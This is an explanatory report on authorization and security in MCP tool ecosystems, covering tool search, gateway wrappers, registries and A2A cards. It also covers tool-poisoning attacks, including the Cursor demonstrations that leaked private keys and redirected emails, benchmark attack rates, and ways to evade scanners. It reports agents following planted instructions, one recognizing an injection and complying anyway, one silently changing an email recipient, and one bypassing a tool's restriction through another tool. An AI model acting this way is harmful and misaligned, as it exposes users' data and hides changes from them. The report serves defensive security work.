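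There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of MCP servers that lack per-tool checks. Servers that don't require sign-in are easier to count, because a researcher can send each one a request without a token and see whether it answers. That number would still be hard to interpret, because an open server can be harmless if it only searches public documentation, and a server that requires sign-in can still let every signed-in user delete customer records. The Kubernetes server had this kind of weakness despite its login token.

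Counting missing per-tool checks would take more work. Researchers could search the code of open-source servers for a check in the part that handles `tools/call`, much as Alexander's survey did for session identifiers. This search would miss checks made elsewhere, such as in a gateway or the database behind the server, and would include checks that don't work, like DeepTutor's. Researchers would also need to know what each operator wanted to forbid, which is rarely in the code.

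The question is much easier to answer for a single server, because the operator knows the policy. The memory service's advisory recommends automated tests in which a read-only client directly calls the tools that write data. The tests pass only if the server refuses the call before touching the stored data. An operator can run these tests on test data for each kind of user and each route into the server. One such test would have found the flaw in the old Kubernetes server.

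## What changes when an agent searches for tools while it works?

An agent that searches for tools starts a task with a short list of them and adds more as needed. This lets it use catalogues of thousands of tools, but it also makes the list an even worse guide to what the agent is allowed to do, because the model writes the searches. If finding a tool counted as permission to call it, the model could expand its own permissions by searching, and anyone who planted text that influenced the search could expand them too.

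### Why agents stopped loading every tool

Loading every tool definition at the start uses many tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the definitions in a typical setup with five servers (GitHub, Slack, Sentry, Grafana and Splunk) take up about 55,000 tokens before the model does any work. Searching usually cuts this by more than 85%, because the model loads only the three to five tools it needs.

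Long lists of tools can also make models choose worse. According to Anthropic, Claude's choices start to get worse at 30 to 50 tools. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) measured the decline on ToolBench, a public collection of tool-use tasks. With every definition loaded, the model picked the right tool 92.4% of the time from 15 tools, but only 78.2% of the time from 640. With 3,616 tools, a search that first narrowed the choice kept accuracy at 81.6%. Accuracy can also depend on how similar the tools are. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which adding similar tools lowered it.

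Searching doesn't always improve accuracy, though. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4, its main model in March 2026, on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers connected. Having the model search for tools instead of loading every function cut token use by 47% and left accuracy the same.

The savings have made search a common default. It is on by default in Anthropic's agent development kit, according to Anthropic's *Scale to many tools with tool search*. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examined the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenAI's Codex does not load MCP tools up front by default. Another agent, Hermes, switches to search when definitions from MCP servers and plugins would fill more than 10% of the context.

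### How a search adds a tool

Suppose the help desk's server has grown from four tools to 400, and the employee asks for the record of a customer who wrote in this morning. With Anthropic's search, the steps are:

1. The application sends Anthropic all 400 definitions and marks most of them `defer_loading`. The model receives only the search tool and the few tools that the developer left unmarked.
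2. The model writes a query, either as a text pattern or in ordinary words. For ordinary words, the search uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query.
3. Anthropic's software compares the query with the tools' names and descriptions and those of their arguments. It returns up to five matches unless the model asks for a different number.
4. The software adds the full definitions of the matches to the conversation, and the model requests a call to `read_customer`.
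5. The application runs the call or refuses it.

Searching doesn't change the last step, and the permission check still belongs there or on the server. Each search enlarges D(*p*), the tools shown to the caller, but not A(*p*), the permitted calls. NanoGPT, a company that resells access to models, states in its documentation that its search doesn't "grant permission to use" a function or bypass an approval flow.

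Deferring a tool's definition doesn't necessarily hide the tool from the model. OpenAI's *Tool search* recommends grouping functions, in which case the model at first receives only each group's name and description. But if a developer defers a single function outside any group, such as `delete_customer`, the model still receives that function's name and description. Only the input schema is held back, which saves a few tokens but doesn't conceal that the function exists.

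The two companies also differ in whether a search can add tools that the application didn't supply at the start. Developers can write their own search for Claude, but its results can only point to definitions already in the request, and any other name produces an error. OpenAI also lets an application run the search itself and return tools that were not in the original request. This is useful when the tools depend on the agent's current project or customer, but nobody can review the full catalogue before the task starts. OpenAI advises developers who do this to validate the schemas and expose only trusted definitions.

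Searches also fail in ways that lists don't. LiteLLM, a gateway for models and tools, matches keywords by default. Its *MCP Tool Search* gives the example of a search for "FX" that misses a tool described as fetching "foreign exchange rates". A help-desk agent that searches for "money back" might miss `issue_refund`. An empty result could mean that the employee may not issue refunds, that no refund tool exists, or that the agent used the wrong words. A provider can also word its tool's description to push the tool up the results.

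### One tool that calls all the others

Many hosts can call only the tools on the list they fetched at the start. Gateways get around this by replacing the whole catalogue with two tools, one that searches and one that runs whatever the search finds. MuleSoft's *MCP Tools Progressive Disclosure Policy* calls them `search_tools` and `invoke_tool`. With such a gateway in front of the help desk's server, a request to delete a customer looks like this:

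```
request:  { "method": "tools/call",
            "params": { "name": "invoke_tool",
                        "arguments": {
                          "name": "delete_customer",
                          "arguments": { "customer_id": "4417" } } } }
```

The outer name is `invoke_tool`, and it would be the same if the agent were searching tickets. A permission check that reads only the outer name can't distinguish between the two. If the company wants the agent to do anything at all, it has to allow `invoke_tool`, and then it has allowed everything:

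| What the junior employee's agent requests | Check on the outer name | Check on the inner name | Check on the inner name and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_tickets`, "late delivery" | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| `read_customer`, this morning's customer | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| `read_customer`, the employee's ex-husband | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| `issue_refund`, any order | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
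| `delete_customer`, any customer | Allowed | Refused | Refused |

The header that MCP introduced in July doesn't solve this, because it repeats the outer name. A gateway that reads the header instead of opening the message would get `invoke_tool` every time. Similarly, if an agent accidentally deleted something, logs that record only the outer name would show that it had invoked a tool, but not which one.

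MuleSoft's gateway solves this by passing each message through a series of policies. The search policy unwraps the request above into an ordinary call to `delete_customer` before the access policy examines it. If an operator puts the access policy first, it checks only the wrapper, "creating an authorization bypass", as MuleSoft warns. A junior employee's agent could then delete customers even though both policies work as designed.

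Other gateways send the inner call through the same checks as a direct call. In LiteLLM's example, a user whose key covers only a `math` server tries to reach a deletion tool on another server through the general tool and is refused. Aklivity's *Tool Discovery* describes the same approach for its own gateway. *Agentao* (2026) presents a system for running agents that applies one permission function to every tool, whether the tool comes from local code or an MCP server. A single function is easier to get right than a separate check for each route, which is the design that led to Obot's gap.

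According to FastMCP, a toolkit for building MCP servers, its search "controls discovery, not access", so an agent can still call hidden tools, subject to the server's usual checks. Some MCP tools exist only for an app's buttons and menus, and hosts normally remove them from the tool list they give the model. That filter doesn't apply to search results, because they reach the host as a tool's output, so FastMCP removes these tools from the results itself.

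Some general tools exist to let an agent call tools that a shortened list leaves out. Docs.rs' *Module tool_visibility* documents one called `ctx_call`, which the software always advertises when it shows less than the full list. This is sensible for saving tokens, but it means that shortening the list can't restrict which tools the agent can call.

Checking the inner name is still not enough, as the ex-husband's record shows. *ToolFence* (2026) gives another example: once the payment tool `send_money` is on an allowlist, the model can supply any recipient. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular frameworks for building agents, look up a tool by name and run it with the arguments the model supplied. They can check that a customer number has the right format, but by default they don't check whether the caller may use that number.

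A general tool also weakens the other safeguards that hosts attach to individual tools. If the employee clicks "always allow" on a request to search tickets, and the host stores that choice under `invoke_tool`, the choice also covers deletions. Annotations have a similar problem because each tool can have only one set. The gateway can't accurately mark `invoke_tool` as read-only, because the tool can also be used for deletions. But if the gateway marks it as possibly destructive, the employee gets a warning for every search and soon stops reading the warnings.

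According to *Harness Engineering*, OpenCode, another coding agent, has an experimental mode that gives the model a single tool for running scripts. The model writes scripts that use the tools in the MCP catalogue. One script could search tickets, read ten customers' records and delete an eleventh customer's. There may be no single tool name to check before the script runs, so the check has to happen each time the script calls a tool.

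### Tools that arrive after the approval

A company can approve tools by name or approve everything a server offers. In an example from Anthropic's documentation for its agent development kit, a wildcard pre-approves every tool on a server, and the agent finds those tools by searching. The developer of a help-desk agent might write `mcp__helpdesk__*`, which approves any tool from the help-desk server, when the server has only tools for reading and searching. If the provider later adds `export_customers`, the wildcard also covers it. An agent trying to count the customers affected by late deliveries could then find and use the new tool without the host prompting anyone for approval.

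Whether this is a mistake depends on what the developer meant. If the company runs the server and reviews each new tool before release, allowing "whatever this server offers" may be a reasonable policy. If an outside provider runs the server, the same wildcard lets that provider decide what the host will run without asking for approval. The server may still refuse a call, but that offers little protection against a tool the same provider added.

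Searching makes such additions harder to notice. When a host loads every definition at the start, a careful developer can read the list. With deferred loading, a new tool may go unseen until a query matches it. The set of loaded tools can also change during a long task. In Anthropic's kit, a tool stays loaded until the software condenses older messages to save space, after which the agent must search again. The second search could return a tool that didn't exist during the first.

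Approving tools by exact name prevents new ones from being approved automatically, although a provider can still change what an approved tool does. Someone also has to update the list whenever the server gains a useful tool. A host could reduce that work by recording which tools existed when the user gave approval and asking only about later ones. Whichever method it uses, the host must apply its rules to tools that arrive late, which OpenClaw failed to do with its bundled tools.

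An agent can even call a new tool without having seen it. tianpan.co's *The MCP Tool List Grew Mid-Session and Your Agent Called a Tool* describes how a model might guess a common name such as `create_issue` just after a server adds a tool with that name. The server has no reason to object, since the tool exists and the caller has signed in. The post proposes several remedies:

- The host refuses any call to a tool that isn't on its stored list.
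- Each call includes the version of the list that the agent was using, and the server rejects outdated versions.
- The server remembers which tools it has shown in each session.
- The host logs which list first showed the agent each tool it called.

The first of these adds little overhead and would stop an agent from calling a tool whose name it guessed. But if the agent makes that call through a general tool such as `invoke_tool`, the host finds `invoke_tool` on its list and lets the call through. The second would show that the agent had an up-to-date list, but a junior employee's agent can have a current list that includes `issue_refund` even if the employee isn't authorized to issue refunds. The third relied on sessions, which MCP has since dropped.

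The post correctly distinguishes between listing what exists and authorizing what the agent may do. But it recommends treating the tool list as the authorization and fetching it again whenever permissions might have changed. If the provider writes the list, the provider can expand the agent's permissions at every refresh.

### What a registry entry certifies

An agent, or the person setting it up, may also search for whole servers. An entry in the official MCP Registry shows that its publisher controlled the namespace, which is the first part of the server's name. In Model Context Protocol's example, only someone signed in to the GitHub account `alice` can publish `io.github.alice/weather-server`. A company can instead prove that it controls a web domain and use a name based on that domain.

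This is useful because it stops a stranger from publishing under a company's exact name. It doesn't establish that Alice is honest, that her code is safe or that her server will treat customers' data properly, and it doesn't stop someone else from registering a name that looks like hers. The entry also doesn't guarantee the definitions that the model reads, which the server sends after the host connects.

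The Registry leaves security scanning to others. According to its Model Context Protocol documentation, the sites that host the software packages do their own scanning, and marketplaces that copy the Registry's entries can add checks and ratings. Antanavicius, one of the Registry's maintainers, told Socket before the launch that they were putting off code scanning and countermeasures against malicious tool descriptions until after the first version.

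The Model Context Protocol Registry's moderation policy tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware and spam, but the policy says they won't remove a server for having security vulnerabilities, so a server with the same flaw as the old Kubernetes server could stay listed. The Registry's announcement describes removal as following a report from the community (Model Context Protocol, 2025). After removal, the entry normally remains available through the Registry's API with the status "deleted", and each marketplace has to act on that status.

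These limits matter less if people use the Registry as its maintainers intend. They designed it mainly for marketplaces and other catalogues, and they say that host applications should not read it directly. A company can have its hosts read a private catalogue instead, one that includes only servers it has reviewed. It still has to decide who may use each server. For example, a help desk that approves a refund server has to decide who may issue refunds. A host that let its agent connect to anything in the official Registry would skip both the review and the decision about who may use the server.

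### Agent2Agent's two cards

Agents can look for other agents as well as tools. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, each agent publishes a card with its name, address, skills and the kind of sign-in it requires. The public card can also indicate that callers can fetch a fuller version after signing in. For example, a courier company's agent might list parcel tracking on its public card but include parcel redirection only on the fuller one.

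An MCP server may also tailor its tool list to the caller's token, but A2A makes the two levels explicit, which makes it easier for a company to advertise an agent without revealing everything the agent does. The fuller card is still only a description. The help desk's agent may learn from it that the courier can redirect parcels, but the courier must still check whether this caller may redirect a given parcel.

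That check can be harder to place in A2A than in MCP. An MCP call names a tool, whereas an A2A caller can send a request in ordinary language and leave the other agent to work out the steps. The request may not name the skill the courier's agent will use, so the courier has to check permission when its agent tries to change the delivery address. Gateways can at least narrow the search beforehand. For example, LiteLLM's search tool for A2A agents returns only those the caller's key can reach.

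## How can the text describing a tool redirect an agent?

A model reads a tool's definition before anyone calls the tool, so a provider can put instructions in the definition that the model may follow. This is called tool poisoning. The instructions can be about any tool the agent has, including tools from other servers, so an agent can do harm without calling the poisoned tool.

### From a definition to a misdirected call

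Suppose a help-desk supervisor also needs to convert prices, and adds a currency server from an unknown provider to the host. The server offers one tool, `convert_currency`. An attack could then go like this:

1. The provider publishes a definition that describes the conversion correctly, but adds a false rule about how refunds work.
2. The host requests the server's tools and receives the definition.
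3. The host puts the definition in the model's context, next to the help desk's own tools.
4. The supervisor asks the agent to refund a customer for a late delivery.
5. The model applies the false rule and requests `issue_refund` with the attacker's account as the destination.
6. The help desk's server sees a refund request from a supervisor's agent, which is allowed to issue refunds, and pays.

The poisoned definition is in D(*p*), the set of tools shown to the agent, and it changes which of the permitted calls in A(*p*) the agent requests. Even if the company forbade every call to `convert_currency`, the refund would still go to the attacker, because the definition would still be in the context. To prevent this, either the host has to keep the definition away from the model, or a check has to detect that the refund is going to the wrong account.

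### Which fields can carry instructions

The description is the obvious place for planted text, because it is free-form and the model needs it to choose a tool. Other fields work too:

| Field | Normal purpose | How a dishonest provider could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Identifies the tool | To suggest that the tool is official or compulsory |
| Description | Explains what the tool does and when to use it | To add rules about this tool or others |
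| Descriptions of inputs | Explain what to enter in each input | To ask for information the tool doesn't need |
| Annotations | Give hints about the tool's behavior | To add text aimed at the model |

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When MCP Servers Attack*, note that hosts can choose which of a tool's fields to pass to the model, but the model needs at least the name, description and input schema. Their example of a deceptive input is a restaurant-booking tool that asks for health data, supposedly to prevent allergic reactions. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes an attack variant in which instructions in a tool's description change the inputs the model enters.

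The model can't check any of this text against what the tool does, because it never sees the tool's code. It therefore can't rule out that the false rule about refunds is a real requirement of the company's payment system.

### The Cursor demonstrations

Invariant Labs, a security company, introduced the term "tool poisoning" in its *MCP Security Notification* of 1 April 2025. It demonstrated the attack twice on Cursor, a coding assistant, both times with a tool described as adding two numbers.

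In one demonstration, a tool for adding numbers had an extra input, and its description included instructions for the model to fill that input with the contents of certain files. When the user asked for a sum, Cursor's agent read the user's private keys for logging in to other computers and the user's MCP settings, which often contain passwords for other servers. It then sent both to the malicious server in the tool call. The user had to approve the call, but Cursor's approval dialog didn't show the full input. If the host had blocked the call, the agent might still have read the files, but it wouldn't have sent them.

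In the other demonstration, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one for sending email and a malicious one with the adding tool. The adding tool's description now contained a false rule about the email tool. When the user asked the agent to email a specific person, the agent sent the message to the attacker's address instead and didn't mention the change in its reply. This is description shadowing, in which text in one tool's definition changes how the agent uses another tool.

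The agent called only the email tool, which the user trusted and had asked it to use, so refusing calls to the adding tool would not have prevented the attack. Only the recipient of the email was wrong. The two servers never communicated, and the malicious one didn't need access to the email server, because the model read the malicious server's text and then wrote the email call.

The demonstrations showed that the attack was possible in a popular product, but not how often it would work or whether other models would resist it.

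### Success rates in 2025

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) published the first benchmark for tool poisoning, *MCPTox*, built from 353 tools on 45 real MCP servers. In each test, they placed a poisoned tool in the model's context alongside a real server's tools, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded the tool call it wrote. The paper reports 1,348 test cases in total, but its counts by type add up to 1,497.

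MCPTox counts an attack as successful only if the model does the harm by calling one of the real tools, and as a failure if the model calls the poisoned tool itself. It therefore measures attacks that a host can't stop by refusing calls to the poisoned tool.

Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off had the lowest, at 5.1%. The most effective attacks, which worked 46.7% of the time, changed an input in a call that the user wanted, as in Invariant Labs' email demonstration. Attacks that got the model to make a different call worked 36.7% of the time when the user asked for something the poisoned tool claimed to do, and 26.7% when the user asked for something else. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed input is harder to notice because the rest of the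 call matches the request.

Models rarely recognized the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model carried out the user's request as if the planted text weren't there. This protects the user in that instance, but it gives little reason to expect the model to ignore a better-worded instruction.

Wang and colleagues also took malicious instructions from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that puts them in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. With Qwen3-8b in reasoning mode, these instructions succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the instructions written for MCPTox. One possible reason is that a tool result is the newest text in the context, while a description is one of many that the model read at the start. A model that resists instructions copied from tool results into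 descriptions may therefore still be vulnerable to instructions written for descriptions.

### When software improves the wording

Benchmarks with fixed wording can understate the risk, because a real attacker can revise the text until it works. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with software that rewrote poisoned descriptions to make them more effective and less suspicious. The test used the 548 MCPTox cases in which the planted text redirects the agent to a different real tool.

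The rewriting raised the success rate with most models. The rate rose from 59.5% to 82.9% with o1-mini and from 44.8% to 78.4% with DeepSeek-V3, but only from 66.0% to 66.7% with DeepSeek-R1. It was highest with GPT-3.5-turbo, at 84.2%, compared with 48.2% for the original wording. That comparison is hard to interpret because the MCPTox paper reports a rate of 1.2% for the same model on this type of attack. The two papers agree much more closely on most of the other models they both tested.

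The experiment shows that rewritten descriptions can produce a higher rate than the one measured with a single set. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so rewritten text may work differently on newer ones.

### Success rates in 2026

MCPTox recorded the calls that models wrote but didn't run them. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, gave agents working tools and checked what happened. They put a made-up secret in a folder the agents could read and set up a web server, standing in for the attacker's, to log anything it received.

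A July 2026 study tested 18 models on 45 attack scenarios. It ran each model through eleven agent frameworks, which are ready-made code for connecting models to tools, and through a direct connection with no framework, for a total of 9,720 combinations of model, scenario and setup. In 26 of the scenarios, the planted text was in a tool's description. The rest used other fields, such as input descriptions and annotations, or other routes, such as tool results.

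Leaving out errors and skipped runs, the attacks succeeded in 2,113 of 9,215 runs, or 22.9%. But "succeeded" covers outcomes of different severity:

| What happened | Runs | Share of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the attacker's web server | 255 | 12.1% |
| The agent contacted the web server without sending the secret | 487 | 23.0% |
| The agent made a harmful call, but nothing reached the web server | 1,371 | 64.9% |

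The researchers confirmed the theft of the secret in about 3% of all runs. A real attacker could probably steal it more often. In 1,067 of the runs where nothing arrived, the agent had called a dummy tool on the malicious server that recorded the call but didn't send anything on, and a real attacker would have built a working tool.

Attack scenarios that used annotations succeeded 24.3% of the time, nearly as often as those that used ordinary poisoned descriptions (27.2%). MCP requires clients to distrust annotations from untrusted servers, but this doesn't help if the host passes them to the model anyway. Text hidden in invisible characters failed in all 209 runs.

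### Model or framework?

Most of the variation came from the models. The attacks succeeded in 0.4% of runs with Claude Fable 5, 1.5% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 12.4% with GPT-5.5, but 44.1% with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 49.7% with Amazon's Nova Pro. Most frameworks, by contrast, had nearly the same rate as one another when the researchers pooled all the models:

| Connection | Success rate | Why it differs |
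|---|---|---|
| AG2 | 4.6% | It rarely completes the outgoing call |
| Pydantic AI | 16.6% | It rejects tools with duplicate names |
| Eight other frameworks | 23.4% to 26.1% | No clear difference |
| Direct connection, no framework | 25.3% | Baseline |
| smolagents | 34.4% | It presents tools to the model as code |

The direct connection falls within the range of the eight similar frameworks, which suggests the frameworks had little effect overall. Shaikh and Montaruli also read the frameworks' source code and found that all eleven pass tool descriptions to the model without checking them.

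The two frameworks with lower rates had them because of how they handle tools, not because they were designed to stop poisoned text. Pydantic AI does not allow two tools with the same name, and 14 of the scenarios happened to reuse a real tool's name. With AG2, the model still wrote the harmful calls, but they were rarely carried out. A developer who chose AG2 for its low rate could lose the protection by changing how AG2 runs tools.

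The framework had a larger effect on some models than the pooled rates suggest. Across the direct connection and the eight similar frameworks, Llama 4 Maverick's success rate varied by 36.5 percentage points, and the median model's by 10.2. A company should therefore test the combination of model and framework it plans to use. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) tests 32 poisoned tools through a single client, so differences in its results come from the models.

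A model can also have a low attack success rate without recognizing the attack. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description, which is good evidence that it recognized the attack. DeepSeek-R1's rate is harder to explain, because it was only 3.6% here but 70.9% in MCPTox, where the model only had to write a tool call. Perhaps DeepSeek-R1 often fails to complete tasks with real tools, even when there is no attack. The researchers didn't measure how often models completed the same tasks without poisoned tools, so we can't tell from their data.

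A model can recognize an attack and still carry it out. The attacks succeeded in ten runs with Claude Sonnet 5, and in four of those the model identified the text as a prompt injection before making the harmful call.

Capability alone can't explain the differences between models in the 2026 study. In 2025, Wang and colleagues had concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Switching on reasoning had raised Qwen3-8b's rate in MCPTox from 14.0% to 41.8%. Mistral's models fit that pattern, with the rate rising from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. But Anthropic's newest models were far more resistant than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a rate of 14.5%. Shaikh and Montaruli think the differences come mainly from how much each company invests in safety training. They acknowledge that some models may also have seen similar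 attacks in training, since the scenarios come from published techniques. In that case, the lowest rates might rise if the attacks were worded differently.

### Who should check the text?

Shaikh and Montaruli reported five problems to four organizations, and all five reports were rejected, usually on the grounds that the check belonged somewhere else:

- **MCP's development kit:** its maintainers said that hosts should review tool calls.
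- **LangChain:** its developers said that the library passes on what servers provide, and that it "is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation".
- **AutoGen:** Microsoft replied that its documentation describes MCP servers as trusted.
- **Haystack:** its developers expect users to vet outside servers, but promised to explain the risk more clearly in the documentation.

Microsoft's position is reasonable for a company that writes all its own servers, but it is much more demanding for someone who installs a stranger's currency converter. The supervisor may trust that server to convert currencies, but has no reason to trust it to instruct the model about refunds. If the host treats every installed server as trusted and shares one context among them, the supervisor can't trust the server for conversions without also trusting its instructions about refunds.

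### Scanning for suspicious text

A scanner reads tool definitions and warns about any that look malicious, ideally before the model sees them. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced one ten days after the Cursor demonstrations. MCP-Scan finds the servers in a host's settings, fetches their definitions, and looks for planted instructions and for descriptions that refer to another server's tools. It also records a fingerprint of each definition to detect later changes. Some of the analysis happens on Invariant Labs' computers, so users have to share their tools' names and descriptions with the company. This could be a problem for a business whose internal tool names are confidential.

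The announcement gave no detection rates. Zhao and colleagues tested leading scanners on malicious servers they generated, and concluded that the attacks remained largely undetectable. This is a hard test for scanners that read tool definitions, because malicious servers can also attack through their code or results.

Scanners that rely on fixed rules miss many attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote one that looked for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusually long descriptions. It caught 20 of their 45 attack scenarios, all by matching instruction-like phrases. In the other 25, the instruction was outside the description or worded so that it didn't match the rules. The scanner also wrongly flagged nine of 125 honest descriptions, six of them because they told the model to use a related tool instead. Honest providers have good reasons to give such advice, so a rule strict enough to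 catch description shadowing will also flag some useful documentation.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports even weaker results for Cisco's scanner, which flagged 15.9% of sessions with tampered servers and 16.3% of sessions with clean ones. Its warnings were therefore essentially useless for detecting tampering. The test used only the scanner's rules, although *MCP-DPT* (2026), a comparison of MCP defenses, describes the scanner as combining rules with an analysis of meaning. Some of the tampering was also in the tools' code, where a scanner that reads definitions couldn't have found it.

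Trained detectors can do much better, at least on familiar attacks. *MCP-Guard* (2025) describes a system that first applies quick rules, then a small trained model, and finally a language model for uncertain cases. The small model took about 55 milliseconds per check.

| Scanner | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rules by Shaikh and Montaruli | 44.4% | 7.2% of honest descriptions |
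| Cisco's scanner, rules only | 15.9% | 16.3% of clean sessions |
| *MCP-Guard*, rules only | 38.9% | 2.3% of its warnings |
| *MCP-Guard*, trained model only | 93.5% | 2.3% of its warnings |

The rows aren't directly comparable because each test used different attacks. MCP-Guard's developers trained their model on attacks from the same collection they tested it on, so the 93.5% figure may be too high for attacks worded differently.

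Rewording a tool description can help it evade detection. Tencent's scanner AI-Infra-Guard, using o1-mini for the analysis, caught 17.2% of the original MCPTox descriptions but only 1.0% of the versions rewritten by Li and colleagues' software. A stronger detector caught 77.4% of the originals and 31.4% of the rewritten ones. The software had used feedback from its own detector to improve its rewriting. A determined attacker could do the same, since many scanners are free to download.

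False alarms matter more when attacks are rare, as published evidence suggests they are. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) identified six suspicious descriptions in the registry mcp.so, four of which were demonstrations. Suppose a registry has 10,000 tools, ten of them poisoned. A scanner as accurate as Shaikh and Montaruli's would catch about four of the ten and also flag about 720 honest tools. Someone would have to review all of those warnings to find the four attacks, and would still miss the other six. For a company with 50 tools, the same scanner would produce three or four false alarms, which an employee could check in an afternoon.

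### Writing the description from the code

Instead of judging the provider's text, a host can replace it. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTDESC*, present software that writes a new description from the tool's source code. It works in three stages:

1. It finds the code that runs when an agent calls the tool, and removes the parts that the tool can't reach.
2. A language model describes what the remaining code does. The software first deletes programmers' comments and shortens long names, since a provider could plant text there as well.
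3. An agent tries out the claims in the new description, and the software removes any that turn out to be false.

The last stage catches accidental mistakes by the language model. For example, one spreadsheet tool accepts only formulas that begin with an equals sign. In the first draft of the tool's description, the model wrongly stated that the tool would add a missing sign. The agent tried a formula without one, the tool returned an error, and the software corrected the description.

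The researchers tested TRUSTDESC on 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. An agent completed 84.1% of 208 tasks with the providers' descriptions and an average of 87.7% with the ones TRUSTDESC generated. Half of the tasks were based on the generated descriptions, which may have slightly favored those descriptions. But the providers' descriptions also left much room for improvement, since only 16 of the 52 were complete and detailed, and seven didn't explain the tool's inputs at all.

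Poor descriptions can be a security problem even without an attacker. The spreadsheet tool blocks certain unsafe formulas, but its original description didn't mention this. When the agent tried to enter one and got an error, it used a more general tool to write the same formula into the sheet. With the generated description, the agent could see the restriction and refuse the task.

Generating these descriptions costs little. Each one took 25.7 seconds and cost 1.3 cents with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 52 seconds and 10.6 cents with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Gemini, describing all 400 tools on a large help-desk server would cost about $5 and take just under three hours if the software handled them one at a time. The company would have to generate a new description whenever a tool's code changed.

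The evidence on security is more limited. The researchers generated new descriptions for seven published poisoned tools, and none of the planted instructions or misleading claims reappeared in them. They compared the descriptions but didn't run agents on them. They also tested an attacker who renamed parts of a tool's code to make the tool sound better. Agents chose between that tool and an identical one with ordinary names, so they would pick the renamed tool about half the time if the attack had no effect. Over 15 rounds of adjustments, agents picked it between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, and the rate didn't rise steadily. The attacker couldn't reliably steer the choice, though the highest figure suggests names may have some influence.

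For TRUSTDESC, Ye and colleagues assume that the tool's code isn't itself malicious, that other defenses have already caught any obvious instructions hidden in it, and that the source code is available. The last assumption excludes most remote servers, because users can't inspect the code that a provider runs on its own machines. Even if the provider publishes code, users can't easily confirm that the server runs the same version.

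A company that uses a remote currency converter could have an employee write the tool's description and set its gateway to substitute that text for the provider's. The gateway would also need to replace the input descriptions and remove the annotations. This would take a few minutes for one simple tool, but much longer for a server with hundreds of tools. It would keep text planted in the provider's definition from reaching the model, but the provider could still put instructions in the tool's results.

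## How can one tool take the place of another?

A call can reach the wrong tool if the host confuses two names, the model selects the wrong tool based on its definition, or a stranger has taken over the server behind a familiar name. The call may look normal, and the user may be allowed to make it, so both the user and a simple permission check can miss the switch.

### Two tools called `search`

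The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that each tool's name be unique within its server. Names can still repeat across servers, and the specification gives the example of two servers that each offer a tool called `search`. Such repeats are common and usually not malicious. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) reports 288 tools for sending email in listings from five registries, 169 of them named `send_email`, ignoring differences in capitalization and punctuation.

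Suppose the help desk's agent connects to the company's own ticket server and to an outside company's web-search server, and both offer a tool called `search`. An employee asks whether a customer, Maria Lopez, has complained before. The model requests `search` with her name, and the result depends on how the host handles the clash:

| What the host does | What happens to the request |
|---|---|
| Gives the model both tools under one name | The model provider rejects it |
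| Merges the two and keeps the first entry | The ticket server gets it, if that server came first, and the agent can't search the web |
| Lets the last entry win | The web-search company gets the customer's name, if its server came last |
| Adds the name that each server reports for itself | The right server gets it, unless both report the same name |
| Adds an identifier that the host assigned | The server that the model chose gets it |

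When two tools share a name, letting the later one replace the earlier one is the riskiest choice, because a server can then receive another server's calls just by using the same name and connecting later. Rejecting the request is safer but still a nuisance, and Microsoft Research's *Tool-space Interference* reports that model providers' APIs do this. Fenner's *agent* describes the same failure in the code editor Zed, whose developers fixed it by adding a prefix for each server to the tool names.

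The prefix should come from the host. A server can report its own name, but two servers may report the same one, so the specification recommends against using these names to tell servers apart. Cloudflare's *mcp client api* describes a safer approach in which each connection gets a random identifier unless the developer supplies one, such as `github`. With that identifier, the tool names given to the model begin with `tool_github_`.

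Tool names can still collide when the host assigns the prefixes. Cloudflare's software simplifies the developer's label, so that "GitHub MCP!" becomes `github-mcp`, and a host that does this should check that two labels haven't become identical. Prefixes can also make names too long. A bug report from Drupal, a system for building websites, describes a 52-character tool name that grew to 69 characters, five over the limit, when Claude Code added its prefix. A host that shortens long names must keep them distinct.

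### What four hosts did in 2025

A prefix doesn't help if the host ignores it when making the call. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, found this flaw in Cursor. They connected two servers that each offered `send_email`, and Cursor showed the model two different names, each with a prefix for its server. When the model chose the second server's tool, Cursor ignored the prefix and ran the tool from the server listed first in the user's settings file. It ran that tool whichever one the model chose.

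Cursor acknowledged the behavior and classed it as a functional issue. That description fits an accidental clash like the one in *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*, a Cursor forum post that found no workaround except giving up one of the servers. It fits less well if an attacker owns one of the servers and could receive emails that the model had addressed to the other. OpenAI's Codex has since adopted a more reliable design. According to *MCP Tool Namespacing and Wall Time Tracking in Codex CLI* (2026), its code mode records which tool each name stands for and uses that record to make the call.

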